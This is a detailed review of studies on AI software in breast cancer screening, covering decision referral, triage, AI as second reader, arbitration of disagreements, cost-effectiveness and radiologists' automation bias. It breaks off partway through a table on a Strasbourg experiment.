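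With this rule, the software decided 38% of examinations alone. The programme would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. If the software had read every examination alone and been set to find about as many cancers as double reading, it would have recalled 52.8 per 1,000. Its AUC was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones, and younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result.

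On the confident cases, the software's sensitivity was 85.4%, against 88.9% for double reading. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published rates imply that only about 80 women in this group had cancer, so the study could have missed a real gap of several points. The hybrid missed one cancer found at screening, a ductal carcinoma in situ, because the software was confident and wrong. One of the two radiologists had also missed it. The region's entropy was 0.57, which by the formula above corresponds to a probability of about 13%, high for a case labeled "certain".

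Verboom's team also tested a simpler rule that ignored uncertainty, sending the highest-scoring examinations to two radiologists and clearing the rest. To match double reading, it had to send them 91.1% of examinations, compared with 61.9% for the uncertainty rule. This is limited evidence for the value of uncertainty, because the rules also differed in whether the software could recall women. The simpler rule could only clear women, so it could miss cancers that radiologists had found but never detect additional ones. That left almost no room for clearing examinations while matching double reading. The uncertainty rule also recalled women based on the software's result alone, which could make up for the cancers it missed.

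Those recalls may be the hardest part to accept. Of the women recalled under the hybrid, 19% would have been recalled by the software alone, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Her team's preferred version, quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, would leave only low-scoring, high-certainty examinations to the software and give the rest to radiologists. That would be easier to defend to patients, but without the software's recalls it could no longer compensate for the cancers it missed.

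Radiologists can also defer to the software, letting it decide only when they are unsure. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested this in Iran with four junior radiologists, who read a test set in which a fifth of the cases were cancers. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 70.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. Much of the gain in sensitivity depends on how the radiologists' uncertain answers are scored. Under the study's other scoring method, their unaided sensitivity was already 67.3%, and the rise to 70.5% could be due to chance. This approach suits clinics with inexperienced readers, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading, because radiologists must look at each case to know whether it is difficult.

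### Five pathways in one Australian population

These studies used different software on different women, which makes their designs hard to compare. In *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) tested one algorithm in five designs on 149,105 screening examinations from the state of Victoria. They set the thresholds using a separate group of women and counted interval cancers. Victoria uses double reading, with a third reader for disagreements.

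The software could work alone, advise a single reader, or replace the second reader. It could also act as a "band-pass" filter, which is decision referral with double reading for the middle group. In the last design, triage, one radiologist read the 90% of mammograms with the lowest scores and the usual two read the rest. The table leaves out the advised single reader, whose results depend entirely on how the reader responds to the advice.

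| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 79.8% | 96.0% | 308,091 |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | 0 |
| AI replaces second reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | 160,132 |
| Band-pass | 81.7% | 96.6% | 59,453 |
| Triage | 77.2% | 95.7% | 166,292 |

The band-pass design found 25 more cancers than double reading, raised 779 fewer false alarms and removed four fifths of the readings. If each mammogram in the middle group had two readers, the software decided about 81% of cases alone. Replacing the second reader found slightly more cancers but saved far less work, and arbitration rose by 12%. Triage did worse than double reading because most women lost their second reader and nothing replaced that reading. The radiologists in this part of the simulation did not see the software's results.

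Frazer and colleagues then simulated the software's influence on the radiologists. When a reader and the software disagreed, the reader switched to the software's answer some share of the time, from never up to half. Readers switched only when the software was right in the optimistic version, only when it was wrong in the pessimistic version, and regardless of whether it was right in the neutral version, which is the simplest form of automation bias.

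The neutral case follows a simple rule. If a reader gives way in a share q of disagreements, then on average:

new sensitivity = (1 − q) × reader's sensitivity + q × software's sensitivity

The same holds for specificity. Automation bias therefore moves any reader's accuracy towards the software's, which helps readers who are less accurate than the software and harms those who are more accurate. The average single reader in Victoria had a sensitivity of 66.3%, so deferring to the software half the time would raise it to about 71%. The same habit lowers the accuracy of a two-reader system that is already more accurate than the software.

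Accuracy also depended more on how readers responded to the software in triage than when it replaced the second reader. As a replacement, the software could influence only the arbitrator, and sensitivity fell below that of double reading only once arbitrators gave way in roughly 30% of disagreements. In triage, it could influence every reader. If readers adopted half of its corrections and none of its errors, sensitivity would be 3.4 points above double reading and specificity would reach 97.7%. If they adopted half of its errors and none of its corrections, sensitivity would fall to 73.1% and specificity to 93.5%. Readers had to accept about 15% of the useful corrections for triage to match current practice.

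Real readers presumably do some of each. They are also more likely to defer to a score of 99 than to one just above the threshold, but the simulation treats all disagreements alike. It also does not account for the change in the mix of cases. Under the band-pass design, radiologists would see only ambiguous mammograms, and nobody knows whether they would stay as accurate when reading those all day.

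### Why pooled detection ratios sit near 1

Sossavi and colleagues pooled the 13 studies in their review to compare cancer detection and recalls with and without AI. A risk ratio of 1.10 for recalls means 10% more women were recalled with AI. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | Cancer detection | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 studies | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |
| Triage, including decision referral | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
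| AI as independent reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Decision support | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

Triage looks best, with the same detection, 11% fewer recalls, and 44% to 70% fewer initial readings in most of the studies. But the detection ratio is near 1 largely because researchers chose thresholds meant to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity. In an American simulation, for instance, the cut-off was the lowest score given to any cancer that radiologists had caught in the validation data. On new data, the arrangement kept 172 of 173 cancers.

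Simulations on old records also limit what triage can appear to do. If the software only removes women from the radiologists' workload, the simulated programme cannot find cancers that the real one missed or recall more women than it did. In a live programme both numbers can rise, because radiologists who know that software has removed the easy cases may recall more of the women who remain. Sweden's MASAI, the only randomised triage trial in the pool, was also the outlier, with 20% more cancers found and 5% more recalls. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a prospective study in which a design that excluded two thirds of examinations from human reading raised both detection and recalls by about 15%.

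The independent-reader result depends heavily on one German simulation, which recalled every woman flagged by either the software or the radiologist, with no consensus meeting to dismiss false alarms. Recalls rose by 90%. Without that study, a simple average of the other five ratios is about 1.01 rather than 1.12. Replacing a reader therefore need not raise recalls if someone settles the disagreements, although the number of disagreements can quadruple. The decision-support row is based on only two studies, and both compared periods before and after a clinic adopted the software, so other changes could explain the difference.

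Although Sossavi and colleagues describe the comparison as one with double reading, the decision-referral study by Leibig and colleagues compared the software with one German reader before the consensus meeting, and the "recalls" it reports are the cases that reader flagged. The triage row therefore mixes two questions, whether software can relieve a single reader and whether it can relieve a pair.

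### Which arrangement is cheapest?

Since the accuracy differences are small, the choice may come down to cost. *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) models three strategies for a health-care organisation: radiologists read every mammogram, software reads every mammogram, or software settles the low-risk cases and refers the others to radiologists ("delegation"). The model counts the cost of the software, radiologists' time, follow-up tests and lawsuits over missed cancers.

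A simplified version of the trade-off shows why delegation often wins. Suppose a woman's score implies a chance q of cancer. A radiologist's reading costs r, catches a cancer with probability s, and raises a false alarm with probability a at a cost of F. A missed cancer costs M. Leaving her to the software is cheaper when:

q × s × M < r + (1 − q) × a × F

Suppose, using invented prices, that a reading costs $30, a false alarm $500 and a missed cancer $100,000, and that radiologists have a 10% false-alarm rate and 85% sensitivity. Including false alarms, a reading then costs about $80 on average. That is more than it saves when a woman's chance of cancer is below about 1 in 1,000, so the software should clear her. At Kaiser the average chance was about 1 in 150, so an algorithm that ranks women well would put many of them below that threshold. In a population with more cancer, fewer women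 fall below it and radiologists should read more mammograms. This agrees with Ahsen's account in University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper*, in which delegation works best when cancer is rare or moderately common.

On data from the DREAM Challenge, delegation cost 17.5% to 30.1% less than having radiologists read everything, and it also cost less than full automation. The result depends on the cost of a missed cancer, which the model measures from the organisation's point of view, so much of it is litigation. If courts punished software errors more severely than human ones, that cost would rise for the software alone. Ahsen says organisations might then avoid automation even where it was cost-effective.

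Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, took the health service's point of view instead and counted women's health directly, in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They simulated British women from their first invitation at 50 until death, using changes in accuracy measured in a Swedish trial of Lunit's software. Each human reading cost £25.11, and the software cost about £6 per examination.

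| | Change in lifetime cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers (current practice) | – | – | 1,545 |
| One reader and AI | −£31 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two readers and AI | +£73 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | −£160 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |

Two readers plus AI produced the largest health gain, but at £317,423 per QALY, well above the £20,000 limit Hill and Roadevin used. The gain of 0.00023 QALYs is about two hours of healthy life per woman, which is worth less than £5 at that limit. Compared with one reader and AI, adding the second reader costs £104 more per woman and gains 0.00004 QALYs, or roughly £2.6 million per QALY. Fifteen fewer deaths per 100,000 women is a real benefit, but the same money would probably save more lives elsewhere in the health service.

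AI alone had a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective option because of the money it saves, but its effect on health is uncertain. The confidence interval for its health gain is −0.00077 to +0.00094, more than twenty times as wide as those of the other options, so using the software alone might well leave women worse off. Even the bottom of that range is worth only about −£15 per woman, far less than the £160 saved. Hill and Roadevin also assumed that the cancers software finds are at the same stages, and as often harmless, as those people find. If software finds more slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, the model overstates its benefit.

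False alarms can make AI alone more expensive than double reading. In the Swedish trial behind the British model, the software alone recalled about half as many women as two readers did. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimated that AI alone would miss fewer cancers than double reading (85 against 144) but raise 4,097 false alarms and cost more overall. Radiologists assisted by AI had the best economic profile in that model.

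*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* suggests that using one reader plus AI for every woman is better value than leaving some mammograms to AI alone. Compared with double reading, one reader plus AI saved €8,439 in screening costs and gained 8.8 QALYs. Leaving mammograms with scores of 0 to 7 to the software and giving the rest to one reader saved €29,376 but gained only 5.2 QALYs. The extra saving is about €5,800 for each QALY given up, well below what health services normally pay to gain one.

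## What happens when the AI and the radiologist disagree?

An algorithm that replaces one of two readers usually cannot recall a woman by itself. If it flags her and the radiologist does not, the case goes to arbitration, and the programme finds the cancer only if the arbitrator upholds the flag. In a programme that arbitrates disagreements only:

cancers found = (flagged by both) + u × (flagged by the radiologist only) + v × (flagged by the AI only)

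Here u and v are the shares of radiologist-only and AI-only flags that the arbitrator upholds. The same sum for healthy women gives the unnecessary recalls. Every cancer that the AI adds is in the last term, so the gain depends on v. The arbitrator never sees a cancer that neither the radiologist nor the AI flags.

Old screening records contain a lot of information about what arbitrators decide when a radiologist flags a mammogram and the AI doesn't, but very little about what they decide when only the AI flags it. If both human readers cleared a woman, nobody arbitrated her case, so researchers simulating an AI reader that flags her have to assume what the arbitrator would have decided.

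### Guessing what the arbitrator would have done

One way to estimate the outcome of a disagreement is to reuse the radiologists' original decisions. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, with 275,900 examinations from England and Hungary. When the software and the first reader disagreed, they used the original arbitrator's decision if there was one and otherwise the second reader's. But where no arbitration had taken place, the second reader had agreed with the first, so the simulation always overruled the software. It therefore missed any cancer that both readers had passed, even if the software had flagged it. The software flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, and the simulated programme found only 27 of those.

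Sharma and colleagues reasonably call their detection figures a lower bound. Their simulated recall rates are probably too low as well, because the method discards false flags from the software, some of which real arbitrators would have upheld. The software wrongly flagged about a tenth of the healthy English women, yet the simulated recall rate in England stayed at 3.8%, and in Hungary it fell from 9.2% to 7.8%.

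*Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* (2023), a study of 108,970 screens in Western Australia, estimated that a radiologist and an AI reader would find 6.37 cancers per 1,000 women and recall 3.14% of women. The actual programme found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 and recalled 3.38%. However, the software also flagged 0.72 interval cancers per 1,000 that the radiologists had not found.

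Marinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation*, used the same screens to test how much the arbitrator mattered. In 20,120 of them, the software and the radiologist disagreed and no real arbitration had taken place. The researchers gave each of these a random probability of recall, ran the simulation 1,000 times, and varied the shares of cancers and of healthy women that the simulated arbitrator would recall.

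Even an arbitrator who recalled all the disputed cancers would have raised detection only to 7.30 per 1,000, about 36 more cancers in the whole data set. The possible gain is so small presumably because the software and the first reader together cleared some women whose cancer the second reader had caught. Real arbitrators would do worse. If they recalled all the disputed cancers that screening had originally found, they would also have to recall at least 63% of the disputed interval cancers for the programme to be confident of beating double reading. If they recalled only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they would have to recall 91% of the interval cancers. If they recalled more than 6.5% of the healthy women in dispute, the recall rate would rise above the programme's.

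In their Danish study, Elhakim and colleagues made a more generous assumption, giving the simulated arbitrator the same sensitivity and specificity as the real arbitrators. They report that Frazer and colleagues did much the same in an early version of their Australian study.

This probably makes v too high. Real arbitrators judged cases in which at least one radiologist had seen something suspicious, and a cancer that two radiologists missed is probably harder to recognise. Verification bias also inflates the arbitrators' measured sensitivity.

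The effect on the Danish result is large. At the lower of the two thresholds, the software flagged 139 interval cancers and the simulated programme found 130, which was 100 more than the real programme. It missed 54 cancers that the real programme had found at screening, leaving a net gain of 46. That gain would become a net loss if arbitrators had upheld fewer than 54 of the 100 extra flags.

### How much more there is to arbitrate

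Arbitration increases in all of these simulations, by an amount that depends mostly on the threshold. The table gives specificities for the software and for the human reader it was compared with.

| | How the threshold was set | AI's specificity | Human's specificity | Arbitration with two readers | Arbitration with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | In advance | 81% | 97% | 5.0% | 20.2% |
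| England and Hungary | In advance, to balance sensitivity and specificity | 89–90% (England), 96% (Hungary) | 95–97% | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| Denmark, score of 9.57 | To match first readers' sensitivity | 96.5% | 97.8% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Denmark, score of 9.71 | To match first readers' specificity | 97.8% | 97.8% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

In Western Australia, the software wrongly flagged 19% of healthy women and the radiologists 3%, so they disagreed about at least 16% of them. The software needed a threshold low enough to cause this many false alarms to reach a sensitivity of 67%, just below the radiologists' 68%. In Denmark, the software at the higher threshold had the same specificity as the first readers, but arbitration still rose by more than a third because the software's false alarms were often in different women.

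Estimates of the work saved depend on how long an arbitration takes. The Western Australian total fell by 41.4%, from 223,355 readings to 130,930, if an arbitration counts as one reading. But arbitrators deal with harder cases and sometimes work in pairs. If each arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, the saving falls to about 11%, because the number of arbitrations quadrupled from 5,415 to 21,960. Sharma and colleagues therefore give a range, from a 44.8% saving if an arbitration takes as long as one reading to 30.0% if it takes as long as four.

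### Google's study with real arbitrators

Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with Google's software would raise cancer detection by 17.7% before arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues then had human readers do the arbitration (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026).

The researchers selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres. The software could not process the mammograms of 4,354 women, for instance because they had breast implants or more than the usual four images, and another 44 women had unclear records, which left 45,602. The team paired the first reader's original decision with the second reader's in one arm and with the software's in the other. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every woman whom either reader had flagged. Under these rules, the human arm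 produced 3,449 cases for arbitration and the AI arm 5,283, a total of 8,732.

Twenty-two readers (18 radiologists and 4 consultant radiographers) settled these cases in pairs at their usual workstations. They saw the current mammograms, any previous ones, and the first reader's notes. In the AI arm they also saw boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its scores. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 examples with the correct answers.

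Warren and colleagues counted cancers over 39 months, as Kelly and colleagues did, so a sensitivity of about 50% is normal here. The table gives cancer counts calculated from the published percentages. "Before" means that at least one of the two readers had flagged the woman.

| | Total | Two readers, before | Two readers, after | Reader and AI, before | Reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
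| Cancers found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Sensitivity | – | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | – | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The AI arm found 70 more cancers (17%) than the arm without AI before arbitration, but only 9 more after it. The final difference in sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to +3.2, so the true gain may well be zero. This met the study's target of showing that the AI arm's sensitivity was no more than five points lower. The recall rate was 3.9% with the software and 4.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

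The human arm shows that arbitrators can reach different decisions from the same two human opinions. By definition, the real programme had found all 352 of the cancers in the first row, but the study's arbitrators dismissed 26 of them. They may have been less cautious because no patient depended on the answer, or arbitration may vary that much from one pair to the next. Either way, the study needed to arbitrate both arms afresh. Comparing the AI arm with the historical decisions would have made the software appear to lose 27 screen-detected cancers, when it caused almost none of that loss.

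The software halved the number of first and second readings. The reduction is 46% if women whose images it could not process are included, since they would still need two readers. Arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of women at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a reduction of about 34%, or 31% if the women whose images could not be processed are included. The saving is still substantial, but more senior staff usually do the arbitration, and they may be the scarcest.

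### Why did arbitrators dismiss correct flags?

The paper reports 93 women with cancer whom the software had flagged and the arbitrators decided not to recall. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screen.

The software flagged about 330 of the cancers found at the original screen, and arbitrators overruled 4% of those flags. It also flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, and arbitrators overruled 80 of those, or roughly three quarters. These rates are more informative than Warren and colleagues' comparison of the 93 overruled flags with all 8,732 arbitrations. That comparison makes the number look small, but 3,449 of the arbitrations did not involve the software, and most of the rest concerned healthy women.

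They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false flags, which is 74%. So for the cancers that the software might have brought to light early, the arbitrators dismissed correct flags about as often as false ones. They were good at cutting false alarms mainly because they dismissed most of what the software added. (Some of these flags had the first reader's support, so the rate for flags from the software alone must have been somewhat different.)

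In the simulation by Elhakim and colleagues, the AI arrangement found 46 more cancers than double reading. If Danish arbitrators had upheld only a quarter of the 100 extra interval cancers, it would have found about 29 fewer. The comparison is rough because the software and the country differ, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed arbitrator.

Many of the dismissals were reasonable. Experts had recorded the tumour's position for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the software had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who dismisses a box around healthy tissue has judged it correctly, even if the woman is later found to have cancer somewhere else. In the other 48, the software had marked at least one tumour, but only 24 of these women had no other boxes or missed tumours. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

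Earlier mammograms, which the software did not use, probably played a part too. Three quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. But they may not explain much, because the arbitrators said the earlier images changed their decision in 65.7% of these cases, only slightly more than the 60.0% for all AI-arm cases with earlier images.

In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve thought it was unreliable when there were earlier images. These complaints are consistent with what other studies have found about the kind of false alarms it raises. The readers could not learn from the study which of the dismissed flags had been right.

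### What would it cost to uphold more flags?

Suppose the software alone flags 10 cancers. The London data give an idea of how many false flags come with them. The software made 3,124 false flags for about 105 interval and next-round cancers, or 30 to 1, so 10 such cancers would come with about 300 false flags, among some 4,300 women screened. (This treats every flag as the software's alone, which is a simplification.)

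| Correct flags upheld | False flags upheld | Cancers found | Needless recalls | Needless recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 3 | 90 | 30 |
| 70% | 70% | 7 | 210 | 30 |
| 30% | 5% | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 70% | 15% | 7 | 45 | 6 |
| 70% | 5% | 7 | 15 | 2 |

An arbitrator who cannot tell correct flags from false ones will recall 30 women needlessly for each cancer found. Upholding 70% of the flags instead of 30% would find more cancers, but at the same ratio. Double reading recalls about 180 of these 4,300 women, so upholding 30% of the flags would increase recalls by half and upholding 70% would more than double them. Replacing the second reader removes that reader's false alarms, which offsets part of the increase.

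Arbitration reduces the number of false alarms for each extra cancer only if the arbitrator can distinguish correct flags from false ones. To match the Dutch second readers' six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer, an arbitrator who upholds 70% of the correct flags can uphold at most about 15% of the false ones, and one who upholds 30% of the correct flags can uphold at most about 6%.

In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, readers took an extra look at the mammograms of 1,345 women whom the software had flagged. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, so there were four false-positive recalls for each cancer. Nobody knows yet how many of the women they didn't recall had cancer.

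The table also overstates how many cancers the software would help find. The software often marks the wrong spot, so a woman with cancer may be recalled and then cleared. An arbitrator who upholds 7 of the 10 flags might therefore find only 4 of the cancers.

### Can a programme avoid the disagreements?

*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) describes a design in which the software acts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. If it disagrees, a human second reader looks at the mammogram, and the case goes to arbitration only if the usual rules require it. In a simulation on 280,594 examinations, 87% needed no human second reader, and 2% went to arbitration, compared with 13% when the software replaced the second reader in every case.

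The design saves work by giving up most of the software's extra detections. A cancer that only the software flags can reach an arbitrator only if a second reader then agrees with the software. In studies of old records, this never happens, because the second reader's decision is already on file. Live use could catch more of these cancers if the second reader saw the software's marks, but that reader would then see only disputed cases, and nobody has measured how this would affect their reading.

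Warren and colleagues instead suggest sending women with the software's most confident flags straight to assessment, without arbitration. This sets v to 1 for the top scores, where false flags are presumably rarest. It would also recall some women whom no human reader thought suspicious, the same difficulty as with the Dutch uncertainty rule.

A higher threshold would also reduce arbitration, but the software would miss some of the hidden cancers. To help arbitrators tell correct flags from false ones, the software could compare current and earlier mammograms, draw fewer false boxes, give a confidence value for each box, and show whether each one marks a mass or calcifications.

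Warren and colleagues also think that readers might judge the flags better if they learned which ones had turned out to be cancer. For a dismissed flag, though, this can take three years, because a missed cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or at the next screen.

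## Does a radiologist read better when the AI's result is on the screen?

Seeing the AI's result can make a radiologist more accurate, but the gain depends heavily on what the radiologist does when the software is wrong. In some tests of current software, readers distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with its output than without it. In other tests, readers overlooked more of the cancers that the software had not marked, or dismissed some that it had marked.

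A formula such as CEM+R gives the algorithm's score a fixed weight, whereas a radiologist using decision support judges how much weight to give it for each woman. A mark on the screen also affects where the radiologist looks, so the radiologist's opinion no longer forms separately from the algorithm's, and their errors are likely to become more alike.

The Danish data of Kühl and colleagues show what is at stake. The software and the first readers each caught roughly 230 cancers that the other missed. Suppose the readers had seen the software's marks. Let *a* be the share of the software's 230 extra cancers that they would have accepted, and *b* the share of their own 230 that they would have let go because the software had not marked them. Then:

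change in cancers found = 230 × a − 230 × b

If radiologists accepted 60% and dropped 10%, they would find 115 more cancers. If they accepted 30% and dropped 40%, they would find 23 fewer. Unlike the "either flags" rule, decision support can therefore lead radiologists to miss cancers they would have caught alone.

### The first generation of software

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether they mattered. In 2001 American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

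Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues studied 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software in that period. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that recalls at those seven rose by 32% and biopsies by 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be chance, and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Under the bell-curve model, the same radiologists could have reached about 84% sensitivity at that lower specificity without the software, by recalling women on weaker suspicion. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to 156 needless recalls for each additional cancer found.

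Results did not improve even after radiologists had grown used to the software. From 2003 to 2009, 271 American radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with it and 129,807 without, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost the same. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. This subgroup result is weak evidence, since clinics may have used the software for harder cases. But in an earlier test, radiologists also passed over visible tumours without calcifications more often when the software left them unmarked.

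In an English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader using computer-aided detection software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199, though the single reader recalled more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The trial had no group with one reader and no software, so it can't show how much the software contributed.

The old programs put up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, and radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer marked. Current software learns from large collections of mammograms. The better products match an average reader on their own and usually attach a score to each mark, so a radiologist can take a 90 more seriously than a 12. But better software also makes deference more tempting. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of false marks learns not to rely on the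 software, while one whose software is nearly always right has good reason to rely on it and will be less prepared when it fails.

### When the software is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simulated AI system in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast findings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

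| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the right category less than half the time. That group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow a suggestion that was too high, with a bias score of 4.0 compared with 1.2 for the very experienced.

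These figures exaggerate the danger in a clinic, but it is hard to know by how much. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the experiment did not test the radiologists without AI, so nobody knows how often they would have rated the 12 mammograms correctly by themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of software in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a wrong recall decision, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same advice.

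Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against missed cancers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with brain scans, inexperienced readers judged the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers judged them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times.

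The cancers that software fails to mark are a harder problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with Lunit's marks on the screen. On the 14 mammograms where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and their eyes settled on the images slightly less often (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47).

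However, on the 14 mammograms where the software had marked healthy tissue, readers raised fewer false alarms with the marks than without them, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly flagged a healthy woman without AI, but only two did so when they could see the software's three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. But every reader did the unaided round first, so the drop in recalls in both groups could also be because readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anybody by the second round. Against that, Sánchez notes that the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the software was wrong.

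Taken at face value, the drop from 71% to 39% means that readers missed about 45% of the cancers they would have caught without the software. With *b* at 0.45, Danish readers would have to accept at least 45% of the software's correct extra marks to break even. In Google's London study, arbitrators upheld only about a quarter of its correct flags on cancers that the original screening had missed. These figures show that a loss is possible even with software that is good by itself, but they don't predict one in real clinics, because the 45% is a rough estimate from ten readers and 14 cancers, and the arbitrators were doing a different job.

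### Fewer cancers found can still mean better reading

AI can make radiologists more accurate overall even when their sensitivity falls. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment in which radiologists read a list with an unusually high share of cancers. Without AI, their sensitivity was 81% and their specificity 67%. With it, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. The bell-curve model suggests that if the unaided readers had recalled few enough women to reach 86% specificity, they would have caught only about 59% of the cancers. The AI therefore made them considerably more accurate, but also less inclined to recall women.

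Part of that improvement probably comes from the test conditions. When the same mammograms went through ordinary screening, the original readers had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The test readers made extra recalls because of the laboratory effect, and software set up for ordinary screening reduces them. Radiologists in a clinic don't make those extra recalls, so they would not get this part of the improvement.

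*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested a similar arrangement on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The readers' average AUC was higher with the software. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a 4% gain among 12 radiologists, with no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. The radiologists therefore rated how suspicious each mammogram was more accurately, but this did not measurably change whom they would recall.

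The same report quotes Dr. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, who says that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Readers therefore miss a larger share of cancers in a screening programme, where fewer than one in a hundred women have cancer, than in a test where half do. That leaves more cancers for the software to catch, but readers may also be less inclined to keep searching an image that it has left unmarked. Tests on selected cases can't show which effect is larger in screening.

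### The Strasbourg experiment on second readers

In the studies above, radiologists knew that any marks came from software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the marks from the effect of knowing their source. The study used the mammograms of 220 women screened in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial program, Breast-SlimView, each acted as first reader and marked suspicious areas. The researchers set the program's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the radiologists' average.

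Four other radiologists then read every case as second readers, with the first reader's marks shown on the screen as plain boxes. The marks came from either the program or a radiologist, chosen at random for each case, and the boxes looked the same either way. A second random draw determined whether the second reader was told the source. The second readers could accept a mark, dismiss it or add their own, and their decision was final.

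| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 83.6% | 71.5% |
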